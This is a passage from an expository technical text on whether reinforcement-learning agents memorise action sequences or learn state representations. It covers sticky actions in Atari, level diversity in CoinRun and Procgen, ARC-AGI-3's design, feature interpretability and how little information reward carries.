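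In some longer games, small errors may accumulate until the agent reaches quite different states. If a delayed action changes the angle at which a ball leaves the paddle, everything that follows may be different, and a lookup policy would need to store actions for a great many situations. In other games, the effect of an error soon disappears and the agent continues to see almost the same screens. Success with sticky actions is therefore stronger evidence of general skill in games where errors accumulate.

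Sticky actions do not change the rules or layout of the game, so they may not reveal that an agent has overfitted to its training levels.

A failure is also hard to interpret. When Norton switched on sticky actions in Breakout, each network used nearly the same neurons as before, with a difference of at most four. Norton concludes that the policy was tied to deterministic play but the representation wasn't. That is possible, but the same neurons could be active whether they encode the ball's position or help recognise familiar screens. Researchers would need to test what information the neurons carry to tell which.

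Norton's Pong networks offer a more direct hint that randomness can affect what a network represents. Without sticky actions, networks with fixed image layers used one to three neurons in the next layer. Networks trained with gradually increasing stickiness used five to eleven, perhaps because the less predictable game required them to track more of the state. However, one network trained with stickiness at 0.25 throughout used only three, and the sample was small, so the difference may have another cause.

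### What researchers use now

The ALE's default settings aren't enough to tell which kind of randomness an agent was tested with, because the software that researchers put around the ALE often has its own defaults. The core ALE software has had sticky actions on by default since version 0.5.0. In the current documentation, the Farama Foundation urges researchers to keep the default stickiness and report the value they use.

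| Interface | Default stickiness |
|---|---|
| ALE/…-v5 in Gymnasium | 0.25 |
| …NoFrameskip-v4 in Gymnasium | 0 |
| ALE vector interface | 0 |
| EnvPool | 0 |
| OpenEnv | 0 |
| Dopamine | 0.25 |

The ALE package also includes a vector interface, which runs many games in parallel. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* lists its defaults as zero stickiness and up to 30 no-ops, so a researcher who switches to this interface for speed may turn off sticky actions without noticing. Sticky actions are also off by default in EnvPool, another library for running games in parallel, and in the Atari interface described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

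Castro (2025) reports in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that most implementations still use up to 30 no-ops. Two popular libraries, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, end an episode by default when the agent loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue until the game is over. A shorter episode usually contains fewer changes of action, so a memorised sequence is more likely to succeed despite sticky actions.

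A benchmark's name may not reveal these choices. Castro describes Atari 100k as a test in which an agent gets 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, which is just under two hours of play. This limit doesn't specify how predictable the game is. It makes blind search harder, since the Brute used 125 times as many frames in each of its five games, but it wouldn't stop a network from learning to recognise familiar screens. A 100k score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the stickiness.

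Recent Atari papers use a mixture of protocols. Four that trained with sticky actions also differ in other ways:

- *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) covers 57 games, with all 18 joystick actions available and episodes that continue until the game is over. It notes that most research with sticky actions still gives agents only the actions that have an effect in the particular game, which should make learning easier.
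- *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses a stickiness of 0.25 and the same rules for actions and episodes.
- *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests ten difficult games with sticky actions and all joystick actions, and doesn't tell the agent how many lives it has left.
- *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines a stickiness of 0.25 with up to 30 no-ops, but each action lasts 16 frames instead of four, because two layers of software both apply frame skipping.

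The same stickiness disturbs an agent less when its actions last longer. A new action starts a third of a frame late on average, which is about 8% of a four-frame action but only 2% of a 16-frame action. Researchers therefore need to report both the stickiness and the action length.

Norton trained some networks with sticky actions and others without, as did *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026). *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) trained its policies with no stickiness and no random starts, then retested them with a stickiness of 0.25. This approach is the best suited to finding out whether a finished policy depends on determinism.

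## Does training on many levels force an agent to read the scene?

Training on enough levels generally forces an agent to use the scene, but this can take several thousand levels, and in one maze game it took more than 60,000. Networks trained on fewer levels play those levels almost perfectly but fail many new ones. Testing on new levels shows this directly, because an agent can't have stored the actions for a level it has never played. It also detects lookup policies that sticky actions miss.

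A level is one starting layout of a game. In most of the benchmarks below, a program generates each level from a seed, so researchers can use one set of seeds for training and another for testing. The difference between an agent's training and test scores is the generalisation gap.

### Mazes with rewards that follow no rule

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 small grid mazes. Each maze contains two objects worth 1 point each, two worth −1 point each, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode, so the best possible return is 2.1. An agent that hasn't reached the key after 200 steps loses a point. The agents learned with A3C, a close relative of A2C, and received the walls, the objects and their own position as separate layers of a grid.

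In a second version, the researchers randomly made each object's reward positive or negative, and kept that sign whenever the same maze came up again. No rule connects an object's appearance to its reward, so an agent can only recognise the maze and remember which objects give positive rewards.

The table gives average returns in the simplest maze, an open room, for the three convolutional networks that did best in training.

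| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, the training score is perfect in every row and doesn't predict how the agent will do in a new maze. With random rewards, a network memorised 1,000 arbitrary mazes almost perfectly.

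### Why sticky actions missed the memorisers

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues then tested whether randomness could expose these agents. They ran agents trained without it on their training mazes, this time with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored highly.

With a stickiness of 0.25, one agent trained on ten mazes with tunnels made a few wrong moves in a training maze, but corrected each one and collected both good objects. When the researchers started it from a distant square in the same maze, it stayed in one corner for all 200 steps and finished with a score of −1.34. They describe its memory as a "soft" lookup table, which tolerates small disturbances because the agent has already seen the neighbouring squares.

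The agent came close to the best return in that maze even with a stickiness of 0.99, because the maze repeated the action requested one step earlier, so no request could arrive more than one step late. Every agent failed at such high values under a second rule, which repeats the last action executed, as the ALE does. Neither rule distinguished agents trained on 10 mazes from agents trained on 10,000.

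Starting from random positions exposed memorisation in the ten-maze agent but not in another agent, which had memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards. The second agent navigated easily from unfamiliar squares and still collected the objects that were rewarded in that particular maze. It had learned to navigate in general but had memorised the rewards for each maze. A network can therefore represent the state of one part of the scene and use a lookup table for another, and testing only the first part will not reveal the lookup table.

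### How many levels CoinRun needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which agents have to recognise things in a picture, unlike the maze agents. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles and monsters. The coin is the only reward. The agent sees a 64 by 64 colour image, with its speed painted into one corner so that it doesn't need earlier images.

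The researchers trained PPO for 256 million steps on training sets of different sizes, using either a network like DQN's or the deeper IMPALA design. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | DQN-style, training | DQN-style, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
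| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

IMPALA's gap shrinks from 33 points with 100 levels to about 2 with 4,000. The DQN-style network's gap is still 12 points with 4,000 levels and falls below 2 only with 16,000. In the last row, the agent meets a new level in almost every episode, about 2 million in all, so its training score already measures generalisation. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats an agent trained this way as the gold standard.

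The agents that trained on only 100 levels still completed two thirds of the new ones. Some levels are easy and the coin is always on the right, so an agent may be able to finish many of them by running right and jumping often, without reading the scene. To interpret a test score, we would need to know how well an agent does this way with no view of the screen. Even a high score doesn't show that the agent knows what the coin is for, because it could have learned only to run right and avoid obstacles.

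The number of levels needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and new ones depends heavily on the game. Cobbe and colleagues also tested IMPALA networks with memory in two other games. In one, where agents collect several coins across platforms, the gap nearly disappeared at 6,400 levels. In the other, agents had to find the exit of a maze while seeing only the 9 by 9 cells around them. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones. The gap was still about one percentage point at 64,000 mazes and disappeared at 128,000.

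Randomness during training helped in CoinRun. With 500 training levels, the researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased PPO's bonus for varied choices. Each change raised scores on new levels by more than the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. In the maze experiments, sticky actions and random starts during training also improved test scores slightly, though agents could still memorise mazes with random rewards. Randomness during training can reduce memorisation, but randomness during testing is a poor way to detect it.

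### Procgen and the fixed order of Atari levels

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Every game is deterministic once the level is chosen. Even the enemies in Chaser, which seem to move unpredictably, move pseudorandomly based on the level's seed. So a fixed list of actions could solve any single level, and only the variety of levels makes such a list inadequate.

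The researchers trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps each. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance required as many as 10,000 levels. For routine comparisons, the researchers recommend training on 500 levels, which is near the point where agents begin to generalise.

One experiment by Cobbe and colleagues imitates how Atari games work. Agents always started on the same level and advanced through the same sequence of levels until they failed. In most games they learned to play the first several levels competently, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. They argue that other benchmarks with a fixed sequence of levels, like the ALE, have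 the same hidden flaw.

The ALE offers some variety of its own, because many Atari cartridges contain alternative versions of a game, called modes and difficulties, that players selected with console switches. According to Cobbe and colleagues, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) proposed using modes to measure generalisation, and found that penalising large weights and randomly switching off units in training (dropout) can help agents learn features that transfer better. An agent trained in one mode and tested in another faces a change that no sequence of actions could cause. But a cartridge has a limited number of modes, so researchers can't plot a curve from 100 to 100,000 levels as they can with a generator.

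Varied training also helps outside image-based games. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) report that agents in simulated control tasks generalise if their training is diverse enough, and that they overfit more when their observations come from natural images.

### Why variety works when storage is cheap

Learning speed explains better than limited storage why a network trained on many levels learns a general rule. Every episode improves a rule shared by all levels, while a stored action list improves only when its own level comes up. Limited storage can't be the only reason, since the earlier calculation showed that a network has room for thousands of action lists.

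In CoinRun, 256 million training steps amounted to about 2 million episodes. An agent trained on 100 levels would play each level about 20,000 times over that many episodes. An agent trained on 16,000 levels would play each about 125 times, and one trained on unlimited levels would almost never see the same level twice.

A small calculation shows how this affects what a network learns. Suppose the correct output is 1 in each of N levels, and the network's output in level i is

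s × w + vᵢ.

Here w is the weight on a useful feature that appears in every level, such as an obstacle straight ahead, and vᵢ is the weight on a cue that appears only in level i, such as a particular background. The strength of the useful feature relative to the level-specific cue is s. All weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the average squared error over the levels.

Every level pushes w in the same direction, while vᵢ gets a push from only one level in N. By the time the training error reaches zero, the shared feature supplies this share of the output:

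s²N / (s²N + 1).

The stored answer supplies the rest. In a new level there is no stored answer, so the shared part is all that remains.

| Training levels | Output in a new level if s = 1 | Output in a new level if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The training score is perfect in every row, and the network always has a separate weight for every level, so it could have stored all the answers. In the lower rows, it relies on the shared feature because that feature was faster to learn. If the useful feature is ten times weaker than the background cue, the network needs a hundred times as many levels. This may be partly why agents need thousands of levels in real games, where a colourful background is easier to pick up than the distance to a buzzsaw. The calculation leaves out a great deal,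 including exploration and how a real network constructs its features as it learns.

Results from real networks broadly fit this account. With 10,000 mazes, the convolutional networks of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues scored the maximum of 2.1 when the mazes shared a common rule, but only 1.2 when the networks had to memorise each maze. Limited storage partly explains the lower score, since larger convolutional networks reached 1.6 on the same random mazes. But limited storage does not seem to be the main reason networks learn rules, because larger networks should then generalise worse. In Procgen they generalised better, and the small DQN-style network almost completely failed to train.

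In the platform version of CoinRun, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent learning skills on easier levels that help it on harder ones. At the low point, there may have been too many levels to memorise but still too few for training to favour a rule that works across them.

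### What the features look like inside

Test scores show that an agent copes with new levels, but not what its network has encoded. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun network with PPO for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They then looked for features in the network that respond to particular objects.

They worked backwards from the network's value output, its estimate of how likely the agent is to reach the coin, with later success counting for slightly less. If a is the activity in one hidden layer and V(a) is the resulting value, the credit for unit i is

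aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂V(αa)/∂aᵢ dα.

The method raises the whole layer from zero to its actual activity and credits each unit with its share of the resulting change in value, so the credits sum to V(a) − V(0). A second technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, combines the layer's many channels into a few features. The researchers then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly. In the third of five convolutional layers, they found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

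To check these labels, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove one feature and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Without the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. The feature therefore helped the agent avoid buzzsaws, but the agent also had other ways of detecting them, because the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible.

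By contrast, the value estimate of a network trained on just 100 levels rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features picked out irrelevant objects in the background. This is what a lookup policy should produce inside a network, at least in the part that estimates value.

Hilton and colleagues explain the difference with a diversity hypothesis, which they propose as a tendency: interpretable features tend to appear if and only if the training situations vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features were in the layer that locates objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the layers before and after that one were much harder to interpret.

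To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, judged whether each of eight features per network consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table gives averages over both networks and, for the features, both judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
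|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All of these networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. The trend is large and remains visible even though the judges disagreed. In the same 100-level network, one judge rated 53% of the features interpretable and another rated 9%.

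The evidence is still limited. It comes from one game and mostly from one layer of one network design. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could partly guess the number of levels from how smooth the value graphs looked. The researchers also stopped collecting ratings once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

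Interpretable features also aren't the same as a state representation. Networks trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of new levels, although the judges could interpret only a third of their features. The networks may have encoded useful parts of the state in a form that people couldn't recognise. Another result complicates the hypothesis itself. Hilton and colleagues added variety to the artwork and noise to the images, but this didn't improve another method of visualising features, which had produced only clouds of colour. They suggest that the agent could still play by spotting small configurations of pixels, so the extra variety may not have mattered to the task.

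### ARC-AGI-3: hidden games instead of hidden levels

New levels from the same generator test only the kinds of variation that the generator produces. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises researchers to hold out whole types of situation as well as random seeds. An agent that manages a communications network, for example, should be tested on link failures and unusually busy days that were absent from its training.

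*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) goes further and withholds entire games. It is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models through an external interface, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

The foundation's account indicates that the games are deterministic enough for memorised action sequences to work. Nothing changes until the player acts. Before accepting a game, the developers replay recorded wins and losses to check that the software reproduces them faithfully. Their validation program also maps levels as graphs, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action, and merges different routes that lead to the same state. The strongest evidence is a program the foundation released,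 which scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human actions. A replay could hardly succeed in every game if chance affected the outcome. This evidence covers only the public games, but the private ones use the same engine and go through the same checks.

So an agent that ignores the screen can get a perfect score on the public games. The foundation therefore never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. It also built the private games around largely different mechanics, so that knowledge of the public games helps as little as possible.

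The scoring penalises another way of obtaining a memorised sequence, which is to search for one during the test. A level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, with a cap for agents that beat the human figure. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent earns 1%. In official tests, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, when success would earn only 4%.

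Blind search can't work within that limit. For a level that takes 20 actions, with five keys to choose from, GORP would need about 20² × 5 = 2,000 steps in the easiest possible case, but the budget is 100. Random play, which GORP relies on, would rarely succeed either. Under the foundation's threshold, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although exceptions are allowed for the easy first levels, which count least towards the score.

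An earlier preview of the benchmark gave agents more room to search. Each game allowed up to 96,000 steps, and the number of actions counted only as a tie-breaker, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The paper's agent kept a graph of the states it had visited and the actions it had tried, and solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels. Storing such a map helps in a deterministic game. The best system in the preview was a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, with an action efficiency of 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

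An agent can still exploit determinism when its actions are counted. ARC Prize's developer documentation lists a reset command that restarts a game or level, so an agent that makes a fatal mistake can restart and repeat the moves it made before the mistake. Repeated moves count as actions too, so this is worthwhile only if the agent has already worked out most of the solution.

Hidden games also don't rule out every kind of overfitting. Developers could train a model on many imitation games, or write detailed strategies into the software around it (a harness). The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in mind, then tried them on the others. With one harness, the model Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three, so the harness did transfer to one unseen game. The foundation takes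 this as evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but the result shows that transfer was very uneven, which a single average score would hide.

*Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes programs to model its environment, notes that the hidden games, the strongest part of the test, are not available for general academic use. It reports results on all 25 public games, which have 183 levels. Academic results on ARC-AGI-3 therefore often come from the public games, which a replay program can complete perfectly. To interpret these results, readers need to know how much prior exposure the agent's developers and its underlying model had to those games.

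## Why does reward press so weakly on what a network represents?

Reward has little effect on a network's features because it depends only on the agent's actions, and only in the situations the agent meets. Two networks that always press the same buttons earn the same return, even if one tracks the ball and the other only recognises familiar screens. An episode's reward also carries very little information. Algorithms can extract more training signal from it by learning to predict future reward, but this can teach a network to recognise particular levels, or leave it with fewer distinct features.

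A demanding enough environment can overcome these problems. In CoinRun, training on thousands of levels made agents use what they saw, although their only reward was for reaching the coin. A recent theorem shows that an agent able to reach many different goals must encode how its environment works. An agent with one fixed task can perform perfectly without this knowledge.

### What the policy gradient leaves out

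PPO and its relatives follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the expected return J fastest. Without discounting, it is

∇J = Σₒ d(o) Σₐ π(a | o) A(o, a) ∇ log π(a | o).

Here d(o) is the average number of times per episode that the current policy meets observation o, π(a | o) is the probability that it then takes action a, and A(o, a) is that action's advantage. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | o), is the change in weights that makes the action more probable. In practice, training estimates the objective by sampling episodes from the current policy, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, rather than by calculating the full sum.

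An observation that never occurs under the policy has d(o) = 0 and drops out of the sum. In the two-lane corridor, the obstacle was always in cell 4 during training, so pictures with an obstacle elsewhere contribute nothing. The lookup policy and the policy with a state representation act identically in every picture that occurs, so they earn the same return and no term in the gradient favours either. Training still changes how the network would respond to the unseen pictures, because the same weights process every picture, but no reward corrects those changes if they are bad.

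The gradient also shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions, picks the better one with probability p, and loses Δ points of return whenever it picks the other. If z is the amount by which the network's output for the better action exceeds its output for the other, then

∂J/∂z = p(1 − p)Δ.

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25Δ, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01Δ, 25 times smaller. It shrinks because the agent has become reliable, whatever cue it uses. A network that picks the right action 99% of the time by recognising the clouds therefore gets only a weak signal to change.

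Even a large gradient reaches the features through a narrow channel. Suppose the last hidden layer holds 256 features, and a matrix W turns them into one number per action, which the network then converts into probabilities. After action a, the update pushes the features in the direction

A × Wᵀ(eₐ − π),

where A is the advantage, eₐ is a list with 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and π is the list of probabilities. The entries of eₐ − π always add up to zero, so with three actions the list can vary in only two independent ways. At any one moment, the policy gradient can therefore push the 256 features in at most two independent directions. With all 18 joystick actions, the limit is 17. The directions shift as W changes, so over a long training run the gradient can shape more of the features than this.

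This would explain why PPO lost its ability to handle Suau and colleagues' diverted maze while its training reward stayed high. But reward leaves the network's representation completely unconstrained only for observations that never occur in training. An agent that explores, or keeps learning from old experience as DQN does, gives some weight to states off its usual path.

### How many bits a reward carries

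If an episode ends in success with probability p and in failure otherwise, its outcome carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most one bit, and usually less.

| Probability of success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

The formula gives the same result if success and failure are swapped, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits. Reward carries the most information in the middle of training, and little at the start of a hard task or after the agent has nearly mastered it.

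Yann LeCun popularised this kind of comparison in 2016 by likening intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict the data itself, now usually called self-supervised learning, was the bulk of the cake, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry. In CoinRun, for example, the 256 million training steps made up about 2 million episodes, so the record of successes and failures holds at most 2 million bits. Each image takes about 98,000 bits, and all the images together take more than ten million times as many bits as the outcomes. Consecutive images are nearly the same, so the useful difference is smaller, but still very large.

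Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applied the argument to language models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, so a weight matrix W becomes W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices with few adjustable numbers. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Even the smallest possible LoRA matched the results of training all the weights. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest LoRA had 3 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to hold that information.

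They also give a short proof. A basic policy-gradient update is G = S × Adv, where Adv is the episode's advantage and S is the gradient of the log-probability of everything the agent did. Given the training history, S doesn't depend on the unknown reward function R. Everything the update reveals about R therefore comes through a single number:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv).

If we sort the advantage into m bins, it carries at most log₂ m bits of information, however large the network is. If the agent never succeeds, the advantage never varies, so the update provides no information.

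The bound limits how much information about the reward an update can carry. The screens also affect the update through S, and could leave traces in the weights that way. But S averages to zero over the actions the policy might take, so without the advantage these traces tend to cancel. A more detailed screen gives the network more things to adjust, but the reward provides no more information about which adjustment is right.

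Thinking Machines caution that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an agent that also learns to predict its observations could extract much more information. The figure also applies only when there is a single reward, at the end of the episode. A game of Pong has between 21 and 41 points, so the record of who won them can hold up to 41 bits, and their timing may add more. The figure doesn't cover DQN, whose training targets depend on which screen comes next.

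The self-described speculative blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that bit counts alone can't explain how well reinforcement learning works, since language models often improve a great deal after as few as ten steps of it. The post suggests this is because reward supplies few bits but all of them concern success, while most of the bits in ordinary text prediction concern words that hardly matter to the task. It also reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though imitation supplies a signal for every word.

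This is a good reply to the claim that few bits mean little improvement, but it doesn't apply well to an Atari agent. The post accepts the bit count and concludes that reinforcement learning can move a model only a short way from a strong starting point. A network trained on Atari from random weights must learn both to see and to play from the same small supply of bits. A list of 50 actions, each chosen from three options, takes only 79 bits. A description of how balls bounce and enemies move probably takes far more, though nobody has a good way to count it.

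### How much of the state good play needs

A network can play perfectly while discarding most of the state. Researchers describe this with state abstractions, which group states and treat each group as a single state. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman arranged abstractions in a hierarchy, from those that preserve how the environment responds to every action, to those that preserve only the best action.

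The ends of that hierarchy can be far apart, as the corridor shows. Suppose a bird cycles through ten positions in the background without affecting the reward. The agent can be in any of 11 cells before it reaches the goal, so there are 110 states, ignoring the time limit.

| What the features must support | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a best action | 2 |
| Knowing the optimal value of each action | 9 |
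| Predicting the next picture | 110 |

Going forward is a best action everywhere except in cell 3 of the upper lane, so one yes-or-no feature is enough to act well. Predicting values requires more information, because they depend on the distance to the goal. Two pairs of cells near the goal are equivalent, so the 11 cells form nine groups. A network needs to represent the bird only if it has to predict the picture.

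A network can reasonably discard the bird. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes a good representation as the minimum set of features needed to learn the optimal policy, without features that belong only to particular levels. But several different features may be sufficient in training. In the corridor, "the obstacle is directly ahead" and "this is cell 3 of the upper lane" divide the cells in the same way. Each is a single bit and allows perfect play, but only the first still works when the obstacle moves.

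### When learning values encourages memorising

PPO usually trains one network to produce both the action probabilities and the value estimate, so both depend on the same features. Raileanu and Fergus argue that this sharing encourages memorisation, because estimating value accurately often requires facts about a level that aren't needed to choose the best action.

Their example comes from Ninja, one of the Procgen games. Two levels open on scenes that differ only in decoration. The goal is always to the right, so moving right is the best action in both. A PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, and each finish earns 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, the opening scene is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.9 points in the first level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.1 in the second. The network can't see which level is longer, because the rest of the level is off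 screen. It can predict both values only by recognising the level from its background, learning that black means a short level and blue a long one.

In one Ninja level, the value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly from start to finish, as if it tracked the number of steps remaining. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way. Hilton and colleagues saw the same contrast in CoinRun.

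Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger errors in their value estimates did better on new levels. This correlation is weak evidence by itself. Adding levels makes values harder to memorise and also improves generalisation, so value error and performance on new levels could rise together even if bad value features don't cause bad play.

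The changes to the algorithm are a better test. Earlier work had found that when the policy and the value have separate networks, the policy learns very poorly and shows no progress in many games, because the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy to build useful visual features alone. In a shared network, much of that feature learning comes from predicting values. DAAC therefore keeps a separate value network but trains the policy network to predict advantages as well as choose actions. An advantage compares one action with the others, so it depends much less on the length of the level than a value does. A second version, IDAAC, also penalises features that reveal which of two observations came earlier in an episode.

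Each method was trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. The table scales scores so that PPO's is 100. PPG, an earlier method, also separates policy training from value training, but later passes knowledge of values to the policy network.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

PPG did best on the training levels but worse than DAAC and IDAAC on new ones. Making DAAC's policy network predict values instead of advantages, while keeping its separate value network, lowered its scores on new levels. This is fairly direct evidence that predicting values had harmed the shared features. IDAAC's extra penalty made little difference on average, since its gain over DAAC was well within the variation between runs.

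The harm should be greatest in games like Ninja, where the agent sees only part of a level and levels vary in length. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theory of why predicting advantages helps. Suau later found that advantages give less weight to an agent's most common experiences, which may be part of the reason.

### When a network learns from its own estimates

DQN builds each training target from its own estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found that bootstrapping can gradually reduce the variety of features in a network.

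They measured variety with the effective rank. The researchers ran many pairs of states and actions through a network, put the resulting features in a matrix, and calculated its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the features vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99,

where d is the number of features. If four features have singular values of 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2.

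In DQN agents trained on fixed collections of recorded Atari play, the effective rank rose at first and then dropped, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Four times as much data didn't prevent the drop. Agents that collected their own data had the same problem if they trained more often on each new experience. Scores usually fell as the rank did.

Several experiments point to bootstrapping as the cause of the rank collapse. Restarting the network from fresh weights before each round of fitting didn't prevent the collapse, but training it on the returns that actually followed did, because this removes the network's own estimates from the target. In small grid worlds, networks trained directly on the correct values also kept a much higher rank.

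A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Each round of fitting passes the previous estimates through the same matrix again. If that matrix scales a direction by λ, the direction's weight after k rounds is

1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵏ⁻¹.

After one round, every direction has a weight of 1. After 50 rounds, a direction with λ = 0.95 has a weight of 18.5, while one with λ = 0.5 has a weight of 2. The strongest directions increasingly dominate, and the network represents states that differ only in the weaker directions almost identically.

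A low rank isn't a sign of memorisation, however. A network that gave every familiar screen its own feature would be a pure lookup table with a very high rank. A network with one feature, for the ball's height relative to the paddle, would have a rank of 1 and might play Pong well. Kumar and colleagues note that some merging of states helps generalisation. Their result shows that training on reward can destroy distinctions the network needs, including those that would let it improve. The result also applies mainly to methods that reuse data heavily, whereas ordinary DQN updates its network only once every four steps.

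### Looking for the ball inside the network

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured more directly what Atari networks encode. They used the source code of 22 games to locate 308 variables in the console's memory, such as object positions and the score. They then froze a network and, for each variable, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the variable's value from a weighted sum of the network's features. They scored the probes by F1, which combines how often a probe's predictions are right with how many of the true cases it identifies, and is 1 for a perfect probe.

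The table compares four networks on screens from games that a PPO agent played. The first is the agent's network after training on 50 million frames. The second has random weights. The third, ST-DIM, learned without reward by matching parts of consecutive screens. The fourth learned directly from the correct values.

| Game | PPO's average score | PPO features | Untrained | ST-DIM | Trained on correct values |
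|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
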